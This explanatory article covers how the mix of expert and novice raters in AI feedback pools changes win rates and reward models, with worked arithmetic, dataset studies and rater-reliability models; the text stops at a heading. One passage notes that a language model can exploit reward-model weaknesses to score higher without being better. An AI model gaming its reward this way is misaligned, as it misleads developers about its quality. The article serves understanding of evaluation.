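# Estimating how evaluator expertise affects AI feedback when the mix of raters changes

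## What a feedback pool is and what happens when its mix changes

A feedback pool is the set of judgments of AI outputs that a developer collects in one period or batch, together with the raters who gave them. Raters are usually people but sometimes other models. Developers use these pools to train language models towards outputs that people prefer and to measure how good the models have become. Many pools mix specialists, such as doctors or programmers, with general annotators, and the proportions shift as companies hire, dismiss and reassign people. Specialists and general annotators do not always prefer the same outputs, so a shift in proportions can change the pool's average even when the model being judged has not changed. It may also change how a model trained on the pool turns out. The problem is to work out how much of the change in the average comes from the raters' expertise.

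The work is repetitive. For a Guardian report, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google. Casilli (2025) reprinted the report in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One worker told Bansal that she usually receives a prompt and two sample responses, picks the response that better fits the guidelines, and rates it for any violations. Other raters then get the same case, and if their answers differ from hers, they all meet to resolve the disagreement.

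### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on good answers that people have written. Raters then compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score meant to predict what people would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

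The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding five to every score changes nothing. With equal scores, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. The developer picks the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, the reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, so it can score outputs that no rater has seen.

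The formula has a term for each output but none for the person who compared them. In the standard fit, a cardiologist's choice between two answers about chest pain counts the same as anyone else's.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may produce answers that score higher because of weaknesses in the reward model but are no better. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model.

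### The same judgments as a score

A developer can evaluate a new model by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its output to an older model's. Public "arenas", where raters compare the outputs of many models, commonly fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one score, and publish the ranking. Other programmes have raters mark each output against a rubric and then average the marks.

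Training and evaluation therefore share a weakness. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) treats reward models and automatic evaluation metrics as close relatives, and raises the question of whether the raters behind both know enough. It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether a given pool is used for training or evaluation. Google told the Guardian that its raters' work helps it measure its systems and does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". One rater said that she and her colleagues had no idea where their work on Google's Gemini chatbot and other products went or how it was used.

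### The composition identity

Suppose that a pool contains two groups, experts and novices, and that credentials decide who belongs to which. The expert share is the fraction of the pool's judgments that come from experts. Then

pool average = expert share × expert average + novice share × novice average

where the two shares add up to one. This is bookkeeping, and it holds for any pool with two groups.

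Now take a developer who compares a new model with its predecessor. Experts prefer the new model 45% of the time, and novices prefer it 65% of the time. In the spring, experts supply 20% of the judgments, and the new model's win rate is

0.20 × 45% + 0.80 × 65% = 9% + 52% = 61%

By the autumn the developer has hired specialists, and experts supply 70% of the judgments:

0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 65% = 31.5% + 19.5% = 51%

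The new model's comfortable lead has become a near tie, even though the two models are the same and every rater would answer every question as before. If the expert share went above 75%, the new model would start to lose.

It helps to rearrange the identity. Define the group gap as the expert average minus the novice average for the same outputs, here 45 − 65 = −20 percentage points. As long as neither group changes its mind,

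change in pool average = change in expert share × group gap

which gives 0.50 × (−20) = −10 points, the whole of the fall.

A developer who sees only the pool average can't tell a change in the raters from a change in the model. The win rate would also drop from 61% to 51% if experts had stayed at 20% of the pool and a bad update had lowered the new model's win rate by ten points in each group. The developer can just as easily miss a real improvement. Suppose a good update raises the win rate by ten points in each group, so that experts now prefer the new model 55% of the time and novices 75%, while the expert share rises from 20% to 70% as before. The pool's win rate is then 38.5% + 22.5% = 61%, the same as before the update. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a similar case in which a deployed interviewing agent's raw trend flattened after a stricter reviewer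 joined, although its scores adjusted for reviewers rose.

The expert share is the percentage of judgments that come from experts, which can differ from the percentage of raters who are experts. If a team has fifty experts and fifty novices, and each novice finishes three comparisons in the time an expert needs for one, the expert share is 25%. The group gap is the difference between the two groups' average ratings of the same outputs. If the developer sends hard medical prompts to the experts and small talk to the novices, the identity still holds, but the difference between the two averages reflects both the raters' tastes and the difficulty of what they rated.

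### Three things "influence of expertise" can mean

One meaning is the group gap, the difference in how two groups of people judge a set of outputs, which is −20 points in the example. This gap exists even if the mix never changes. Expertise may not be its only cause, since experts may also earn more, take longer over each task or follow different guidelines.

A second meaning is the effect of the expert share on a score or a reward. Each ten-point increase in the expert share lowers the new model's win rate by two points. The same shift can look larger on the reward scale. If we treat 61% and 51% as preference rates for a single pair of outputs, the Bradley–Terry model converts them into score leads of about 0.45 and 0.04, so a ten-point drop in win rate removes about nine-tenths of the lead.

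Both leads, 0.45 and 0.04, push the language model in the same direction, though with different force. An expert share of 80% would reverse the direction. How much this changes what the language model writes after training depends on how the reward model extends the pool's preferences to outputs nobody rated, and on how strongly the penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Measuring this effect directly means training on two pools that differ only in their mix and comparing the resulting models, which is expensive.

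One of these quantities is a poor proxy for another. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that switching from expert to crowd labels typically moved a model's win rate by only about two points, even though the two pools disagreed on far more than 2% of individual comparisons.

### Why pools change

"Every preference benchmark rests on a hiring decision", Jha writes, and in 2025 and 2026 AI companies revised a good many of those decisions.

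The clearest case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 12 September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people from the data annotation team behind its Grok chatbot, according to a Business Insider story cited in Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). xAI told staff that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). A day later it said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including finance and medicine.

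A cut like that raises the expert share before any specialists join. If a team has 1,000 raters who all work at the same pace, and 200 of them are experts, dismissing 500 novices doubles the expert share from 20% to 40%. With the preferences in the running example, the layoffs alone lower the new model's win rate from 61% to 57%.

In March 2026 xAI was still advertising for bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). But by 3 June it had paused hiring specialists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

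Google's pool of raters also grew and then shrank. GlobalLogic began in 2023 with 25 "super raters", a better-paid tier that includes small groups with highly specialised knowledge, and expanded it to almost 2,000. After rolling layoffs from the start of 2025, super raters and generalists together numbered roughly 1,500, workers told the Guardian. That combined total does not show whether the share of experts rose or fell.

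Elsewhere, brokers now recruit professionals for the AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which sign up bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor places tens of thousands of experts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story in The Star. One reason for the demand is that the models have improved. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* notes that existing reward models and metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further.

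General annotators are still part of the workforce. Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, agrees that the big money has moved to expert data, but quotes the researcher Milagros Miceli, who sees no decline in the traditional data workforce and says "quite the opposite". AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour, and 87% of respondents said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. News reports cover pay, headcounts and layoffs, but companies usually don't disclose what fraction of judgments comes from experts, and the fraction for the industry as a whole is unknown.

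The mix can also change while the raters stay the same. Until December 2024, contractors working on Gemini could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise for it. Google then told them to stop skipping, rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. As a result, the same contractors produced a pool in which more of the judgments on medical prompts came from novices in medicine. A physicist is an expert on physics prompts but a novice on medical ones, so the share of experts depends on the kind of prompt as well as on the workforce.

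Other changes alter how a given rater judges. One GlobalLogic rater's time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, which could shift the averages within each group. The composition identity would then need new averages as well as new shares. Credentials can also mislead if the person who holds them did not do the judging. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a 404 Media report about OpenAI's human trainers under a headline that accused them of cheating with AI.

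### What a pipeline may or may not keep

Analysts can later distinguish a change in the raters from a change in the model only if the pipeline stored the necessary records, most of them routine, when it collected the feedback.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Rater identity (an anonymous code will do) | Estimating a rater's severity, the constant tendency to score low or high, and following the same rater across pools |
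| Credentials or test results | Sorting raters into experts and novices and computing the expert share |
| Overlap, meaning two or more raters on the same outputs or batch | Telling a strict rater from a weak batch of outputs |
| Dates of outputs and of judgments | Lining up a jump in the score with a change of raters or a change of model |
| Item and model version, including items repeated unchanged | Checking whether the raters moved or the material did |
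| Each rater's answer before any discussion | Measuring how much raters really disagree |

Few pipelines keep all of these records, and the methods a developer can use depend on which ones are missing. A developer who has rater codes and items answered by more than one rater, but no credentials, can still look for groups in the patterns of answers. A developer who has the date and share of experts for each batch, but no rater codes, can still check whether the score changes with that share. A developer who has only the pool average can do neither. The last row of the table is easy to overlook. GlobalLogic's raters met to reconcile their answers, and one said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing theirs. A file with only the reconciled answers would show near-perfect agreement even if the raters had often disagreed at first.

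Published datasets have the same gaps. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper, observed that developers sometimes calibrate preference data across labellers, but that the decisions behind this are "not always documented or shared". Jha looked for datasets that could be used to compare expert and crowd raters, but two of the four candidates lacked the necessary records. HelpSteer2 contains aggregated scores and no rater identities. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. MultiPref was suitable because two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons, and the dataset keeps the two groups' labels separate.

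## How expert and novice judgments differ

In the running example, experts prefer the new model 45% of the time and novices prefer it 65% of the time. A gap like this can arise because novices look for the same quality as experts but make more random mistakes, or because they judge by a different standard. A developer can average out random mistakes by hiring more novices, but if novices use a different standard, hiring more of them only measures that standard more precisely.

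### Noise and a different standard

Suppose that a novice guesses at random on a fraction g of comparisons and answers the rest as an expert would. Then

novice win rate = g × 50% + (1 − g) × expert win rate

With g at 40% and the expert win rate at 45%, novices prefer the new model 20% + 27% = 47% of the time. However large g is, guessing only moves the win rate towards 50%, never past it, so it can shrink a model's lead but not reverse it. If novices prefer the new model 65% of the time, they must be responding to something that experts ignore or weigh differently. This could be a friendlier tone, or a confident falsehood that only an expert would catch. In the second case, the novices' errors would all favor the new model.

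If each novice's mark on a scale equals the expert mark plus a random error that averages zero, a large group of novices ends up with the experts' average, and the group gap is zero. A constant difference in severity shifts the novices' average but, unlike a difference in standards, does not change the order of the outputs. An analyst who knows the size of the shift can subtract it.

A small gap between two groups does not prove that they share a standard, because opposite disagreements can cancel across outputs. Jha illustrates this risk with a two-point change in win rate that accompanied far more disagreement on individual comparisons. To tell whether the groups share a standard, an analyst needs both groups' answers to the same items.

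### Two panels that rated the same summaries

SummEval is one of the few datasets in which experts and novices rated the same texts. It contains 1,600 news summaries, produced by running 16 summarisation systems on the same 100 articles. Three experts with a background in summarisation research and five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

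*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares each panel's average scores with scores that a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave the same summaries. Depending on the criterion, the model's scores correlate 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A developer would therefore consider the model a fair judge after checking it against the experts, but would reject it after checking it against the crowdworkers.

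The experts' average predicts the crowd's scores no better than the model does, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07, so a weak model is not the explanation. Narayanan also tested smaller versions of the model. As size increased 64-fold, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never got above about 0.05. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since any one of them predicts the average of the other four with a correlation of about 0.62.

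Analysts would like a reliability statistic to tell them how closely raters follow the quantity they are supposed to judge. What they usually compute is how closely raters follow one another, and raters can agree about the wrong thing. On a scale where 1 means no random error, the panels' average coherence scores have reliabilities of 0.79 (experts) and 0.83 (crowd). By the standard correction for noise, two panels that measured the same quality would correlate at about

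√(0.79 × 0.83) ≈ 0.81

The actual correlation is 0.04. Random error explains the drop from 1 to 0.81, and it can't explain the rest.

In the first round of rating, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did, so a developer choosing a panel on agreement alone would have chosen the crowd. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.41 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowd. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round, in which they could see each other's earlier scores.

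That second round is also a reason for caution, because the crowdworkers rated only once, anonymously. The panels therefore differed in procedure as well as in people, and the data can't be used to separate their effects. Narayanan warns against reading the result as evidence that crowdworkers are bad raters.

Narayanan measured how much of the variation in each panel's scores lies between groups of summaries, a share called eta squared (η²). When summaries are grouped by system, η² is 0 if all 16 systems have the same average and 1 if every summary from a given system gets the same score. It ranges from 0.18 to 0.34 for the experts but is about 0.01 for the crowdworkers, which is what 16 random groups would give. When summaries are grouped by article, the crowdworkers' η² is 0.11 to 0.16, compared with 0.06 by chance. The crowdworkers were responding in part to something that all 16 summaries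 of an article share, and hardly at all to which system wrote the summary.

Article and system together account for less than 17% of the variation in the crowd's average scores, yet those averages have a reliability of about 83%. Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on must therefore be specific to individual summaries, but Narayanan does not identify what it was. Length is unlikely to explain the agreement, because it barely correlates with the crowd's scores.

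Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found that the crowd gave much the same mark on all four criteria. The average alpha between pairs of criteria was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. The crowd's general impression also differed from the experts', as Narayanan found a correlation of 0.07 between the two panels' overall scores.

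Haldar and colleagues also computed alpha between the two panels' median scores and got 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. On consistency and fluency, the two panels' rankings are close to unrelated, not reversed as the negative values might suggest. Alpha also falls when one panel scores higher overall, as on fluency, where the experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries and the crowd's most common score was 4.

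For a mixed pool, the crowd's tiny η² by system has a simple consequence. If crowdworkers give every system roughly the same average, then

pool's gap between two systems ≈ expert share × experts' gap

If crowdworkers score two systems equally on average, a one-point lead among experts appears as 0.2 points when experts make up 20% of the raters and 0.7 points when they make up 70%. A developer who hired more experts would see the gap widen even though neither system had changed. Someone who saw only the system averages would also conclude that the crowdworkers were noisy, when they were consistently judging something else.

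A panel's ratings can separate the systems well, as measured by η², and still be useless. Summary length has an η² of 0.34 by system, so a rater who only counted words would separate the systems as well as the experts did.

### The precedent in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation faced this problem earlier. At WMT 2019, a yearly competition, crowdworkers supplied about two thirds of the judgments and machine translation researchers supplied the rest, according to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020). The pool included no professional translators, and earlier research had found that crowdworkers accept subtle translation errors more readily than professionals do.

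In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate translations from the 2020 competition. The study covered ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, some by machines and some by people. In one part of the study, crowdworkers and professionals used the same scale from 0 to 6, and both groups saw the surrounding document.

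For Chinese-to-English translation, the crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh. The professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, and the crowd's favourite seventh. For English-to-German, one of the human translations was a deliberately free paraphrase. The crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine systems, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine system. The competition's original raters had ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate.

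The rankings make the crowd's disagreement with the professionals look larger than it was. From Chinese to English, the crowd's first and seventh places were 0.08 points apart, with one rating per segment, so chance may have decided some of the order. The gaps between scores are better evidence. The professionals scored the German paraphrase 0.37 points above the best machine translation, while the crowd scored it 0.07 points below. Random errors that average zero would not erase a lead that large over 1,418 segments. Generous scoring could explain part of the difference, because the crowd gave nearly everything about 5 out of 6, which left little room for any translation to stand out.

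The professionals also differed in severity. When six of them marked individual errors in the Chinese–English translations, their average penalties ranged from 3.5 to 6.3 points per segment, even though each marked a similar amount of output from every system.

### Similar tastes, held more or less strongly

In SummEval and the translation study, experts and non-experts disagree about which outputs are better. The difference is milder in MultiPref, where two experts and two non-experts rate each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), "expert" here means a rater with a graduate degree in the relevant field, so the label reflects credentials, not measured performance.

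Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, asked which traits of a response go with raters' choices. For each pair, an AI model picked the response that was more verbose, more formal and so on. They then compared those picks with the raters' preferences, using a measure they call strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the fraction of response pairs with a usable choice, meaning no tie or failed annotation. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. The order of the two responses is random, so chance agreement is 50% and κ is twice the agreement rate minus one. If every pair is usable, a strength of 0.30 for verbosity means raters chose the longer response 65% of the time, and 0.37 means 68.5%. A negative strength means raters tended to choose the response with less of the trait.

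The table gives the five traits on which the annotator groups differed most. Each group has two figures because Findeis and colleagues split its judgments into two sets, each covering every pair.

| Trait of the response | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
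| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts and non-experts both prefer longer, more structured responses, but non-experts prefer them somewhat more. The gap on verbosity is 0.05 to 0.07, while the two sets from the same group differ by at most 0.02, so the gap is probably real. On this evidence, raising the share of experts in a pool would weaken its preference for long answers but not reverse it.

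Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb, which is plausible because a rater who can check the content has less need to rely on its appearance. But the experts' strength figures are lower on most of these traits by a similar proportion, roughly an eighth to a sixth, and extra random error among the experts would produce the same pattern. The strength measure is also a correlation, so raters who choose longer answers may be choosing them for the extra facts.

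Raters who agree on average still often disagree about particular responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the pairs on which raters preferred different responses, leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences. These disagreements made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, for which they obtained the individual ratings behind the published scores. They read 100 disagreements from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories.

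| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
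| Errors | Falsehoods and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The percentages also combine experts with non-experts, but they give a rough idea of how often expertise could make one rater right and another wrong. Errors contributed to between a seventh and a quarter of the disagreements. Much more often, raters wanted different amounts of detail or interpreted an unclear prompt differently. In one case, raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace.

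The sorting involved judgment. When three of the researchers independently classified further examples, their agreement on the full set of causes was only moderate (κ just under 0.6).

### Experts also disagree with one another

Experts may not share a single standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists practiced together with a detailed rubric for 90 minutes, then each rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm than on replies about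 attention deficit disorder.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply set out the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, and said in an interview afterwards that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. This second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

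These two psychiatrists' average ratings for boundaries differ by 1.7 points. If a team replaced the strict one with another rater like the lenient one, the average of the three would rise by more than half a point, even though the expert share would stay at 100%. Subtracting each rater's severity would equalize the averages, but it would not recover distinctions that the strict psychiatrist never made.

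Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to coherent clinical philosophies. The boundaries ratings support this explanation well, because the strict psychiatrist's rule accounts for them. The case is weaker for the other qualities. With three raters, it is hard to tell a philosophy from a personal habit, and people who explain their ratings afterwards may make their reasoning sound more coherent than it was.

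Individual experts often show low agreement in this kind of work. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports single-rater reliabilities for simulated counselling sessions in Japanese of 0.20 to 0.26 on four of its five scales and 0.03 on the fifth. Averaging over a panel raises the first four to around 0.8, although the paper treats those figures as rough because different experts rated different sessions. A stable average is useful, but it may be a compromise between groups with different views that none of the experts would endorse.

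Some of the disagreement between experts and novices is ordinary inconsistency. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals, and had some proposals scored again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight scores, so it is weak evidence of how often experts change their minds. A disagreement between an expert and a novice is less meaningful if the expert would have scored the same answer differently three months later.

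Lin and colleagues also tried to make a language model imitate each expert. Adding the expert's written criteria to a description of the expert's background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one. The experts wrote the criteria after the original scoring, so the criteria may not quite match the standard they had used. A rubric written by experts may therefore fail to make novices judge as the experts do.

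### When a different answer is a wrong answer

Experts are more likely to be right about things that can be checked. In a SummEval record that Haldar and colleagues print in full, the source article reported that the footballer Andros Townsend came on with seven minutes left and that the pundit Paul Merson mocked him for it. According to the machine summary, Merson came on. All three experts gave the summary 1 out of 5 for consistency with the article, but they gave it 4, 2 and 3 for fluency.

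Many outputs mix checkable content with matters of judgment. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model answer Reddit posts from people in distress, sometimes as a friend and sometimes as a therapist. They studied when a reply endorses the poster's version of events, for instance by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Two annotators with clinical training agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of lay raters spotted 18 of them (60%), though with so few cases the true rate could be from 42% to 75%. AI judges found more endorsement in the friend's replies than in the therapist's, but the lay raters rated the two about equally helpful.

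The two trained annotators agreed only modestly on endorsement, with a weighted κ (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.40, compared with 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing. Individual lay raters barely agreed with one another about endorsement, but their average matched the trained annotators' average with a κ of 0.41. This suggests that a good part of the lay raters' trouble was noise, which averaging reduced.

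The lay helpfulness scores are harder to call mistaken, because Chi and colleagues did not ask the trained annotators which replies were more helpful or measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. They also accept that endorsement can be the right response to someone who has actually been treated unfairly.

A rough test is whether a novice would change their judgment after learning what the expert knows. Someone who liked the football summary because it read smoothly would probably mark it down if told that it named the wrong man. Someone who wants 53 words about necklaces rather than 356 would learn nothing from an expert that changes that preference. The test gives no clear result when the novice is the intended reader. Zhang and colleagues include a request from someone who had overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted to know what it meant, with two answers pitched at different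 levels. A physicist can say which answer is more accurate, but the person who asked is a better judge of which one explains the phrase. When correcting for the rater mix, the developer has to choose whose judgment should count in such a case, and collecting more ratings won't settle that choice.

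## Estimating each rater's reliability without an answer key

Some questions about AI outputs have a right answer that nobody has written down, such as whether a summary names the right footballer. A developer with 100,000 summaries can't ask an expert to check each one, but statisticians can estimate each rater's reliability using only the pattern of agreement among raters. This works well if raters make mistakes independently, but when many raters share a mistake, the estimates can rank the worst raters highest.

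### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. In their model, every item has a true label that nobody observes, and every rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. A novice who checks summaries for factual errors might have this one:

| True label | Novice answers "accurate" | Novice answers "faulty" |
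|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 5% |
| Faulty | 50% | 50% |

This novice approves half of the faulty summaries, which a single accuracy figure wouldn't show. If 80% of the summaries are accurate, the novice is right 86% of the time, and a rater who calls every summary accurate is right 80% of the time. The second rater's matrix would have two identical rows, which means the answers carry no information about whether a summary is accurate.

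The problem is circular. An analyst who had the true labels could count each rater's errors, and an analyst who had the matrices could work out the most probable labels. Dawid and Skene used expectation–maximization (EM), a procedure that starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, set out the steps:

1. Give each item the label that most of its raters chose.
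2. Treat those labels as true, and compute each rater's confusion matrix and the share of items with each label (the maximization step).
3. Use the matrices and shares to compute the probability of each possible label for every item (the expectation step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. An item that is 70% likely to be accurate now counts as 0.7 of an accurate item and 0.3 of a faulty one.

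Step 3 is Bayes' theorem. For each possible label c,

P(true label is c) ∝ share of items with label c × product over raters of P(rater's answer if the truth is c)

Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent, meaning that, given the true label, one rater's answer gives no information about another's. Sinha and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that crowdworkers usually don't know each other and can't see each other's answers.

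### One round of EM

Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and two novices are each right 60% of the time. The two labels are equally common, and each rater is equally accurate on both, so a single accuracy can replace each rater's matrix. In 100 typical items, all three raters agree on 34, the expert disagrees with both novices on 18, and each novice disagrees with the other two raters on 24.

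The analyst sees only these counts and starts from the majority vote. The expert sided with the majority on 82 items and each novice did so on 76, so the first maximization step gives accuracies of 82%, 76% and 76%. The expectation step then reconsiders the 18 items on which the expert stood alone. The probability that the expert was right is

(0.82 × 0.24 × 0.24) / (0.82 × 0.24 × 0.24 + 0.18 × 0.76 × 0.76) ≈ 31%

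After one round, the method still favours the novices' answer when they both disagree with the expert. But the 18 items now count partly in the expert's favour, which lowers the novices' estimated accuracies in the next round and gives their shared answer less weight. The expert's estimated chance of being right when alone rises from 31% to 41% to 45%, passes 50% in the sixth round, and settles at 80%. The estimated accuracies settle at the true values of 90%, 60% and 60%.

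This can look like getting something for nothing, but the information was in the agreement rates. If two raters with accuracies a and b err independently, then

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The two novices agree on 52% of the items, so (2b − 1)² = 0.04 and their accuracy, b, is 60%. The expert agrees with each novice on 58%, so (2a − 1) × 0.2 = 0.16 and the expert's accuracy, a, is 90%. Three raters give three pairwise agreement rates, enough to solve for three accuracies. Two raters give one rate for two unknown accuracies, and a pool with one rater per item gives no agreement rates.

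The equations also have a second solution, in which the expert is right 10% of the time and the novices 40%. This solution reverses every true label and fits the counts equally well. Analysts rule it out by assuming that most raters do better than chance.

Sinha and colleagues propose a faster version that rounds each item to its most probable label after every expectation step. On their test datasets it ran up to 7.8 times as fast with similar accuracy. In the example above it would fail, because 31% rounds down to zero. The procedure would stop with every item still at its majority label.

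### What each vote is worth

Once the accuracies are known, the model amounts to a weighted vote, as Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, point out. With two equally common labels, a rater with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)), which is 2.20 for the expert and 0.41 for each novice. Two novices together have a weight of 0.81 and can't outvote the expert. In terms of odds, the expert's answer is 9 to 1 in favour of one label, and each opposing novice divides that by 1.5:

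9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, or 4 to 1

The expert therefore has an 80% chance of being right even when both novices give the other answer. Six novices would all have to give that answer for it to be more likely than the expert's.

A plain majority vote counts every rater equally. With one expert and two novices, it is right 79% of the time, which is worse than taking the expert's answer alone. If a third novice replaces the expert, the majority is right only 65% of the time. A developer who stored only the majority labels would see the error rate rise from 21% to 35%, although the items and the two remaining novices were the same. Weighting votes by accuracy doesn't help with three equally accurate novices, because they get equal weights and the result is the same as a majority vote.

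### Reliability in comparisons

Two common methods add a rater's reliability to the Bradley–Terry model for choices between two outputs. Both keep the model's logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Crowd-BT, from 2013, assumes that a rater follows the true rewards with probability q and the exact reverse of them otherwise. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give the formula as

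P(rater prefers output 1) = q × σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − q) × σ(r₂ − r₁)

The alternative is the Boltzmann form, in which the rater's reliability β stretches or shrinks the difference in reward:

P(rater prefers output 1) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂))

A rater with β = 1 follows the standard Bradley–Terry model, one with β = 0 tosses a coin, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse output. The two forms can look alike on close calls and differ on easy ones:

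| Difference in reward | Crowd-BT, q = 0.8 | Boltzmann, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 65% |
| 2 | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% |

The Crowd-BT rater still picks the worse output 20% of the time even when the better one is obvious, like someone who clicks carelessly or sometimes misreads the instructions. The Boltzmann rater confuses outputs of similar quality but rarely misses a large difference, like a novice who spots blatant errors but overlooks subtle ones. A pool may well contain both kinds.

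### Why the scale of β is arbitrary

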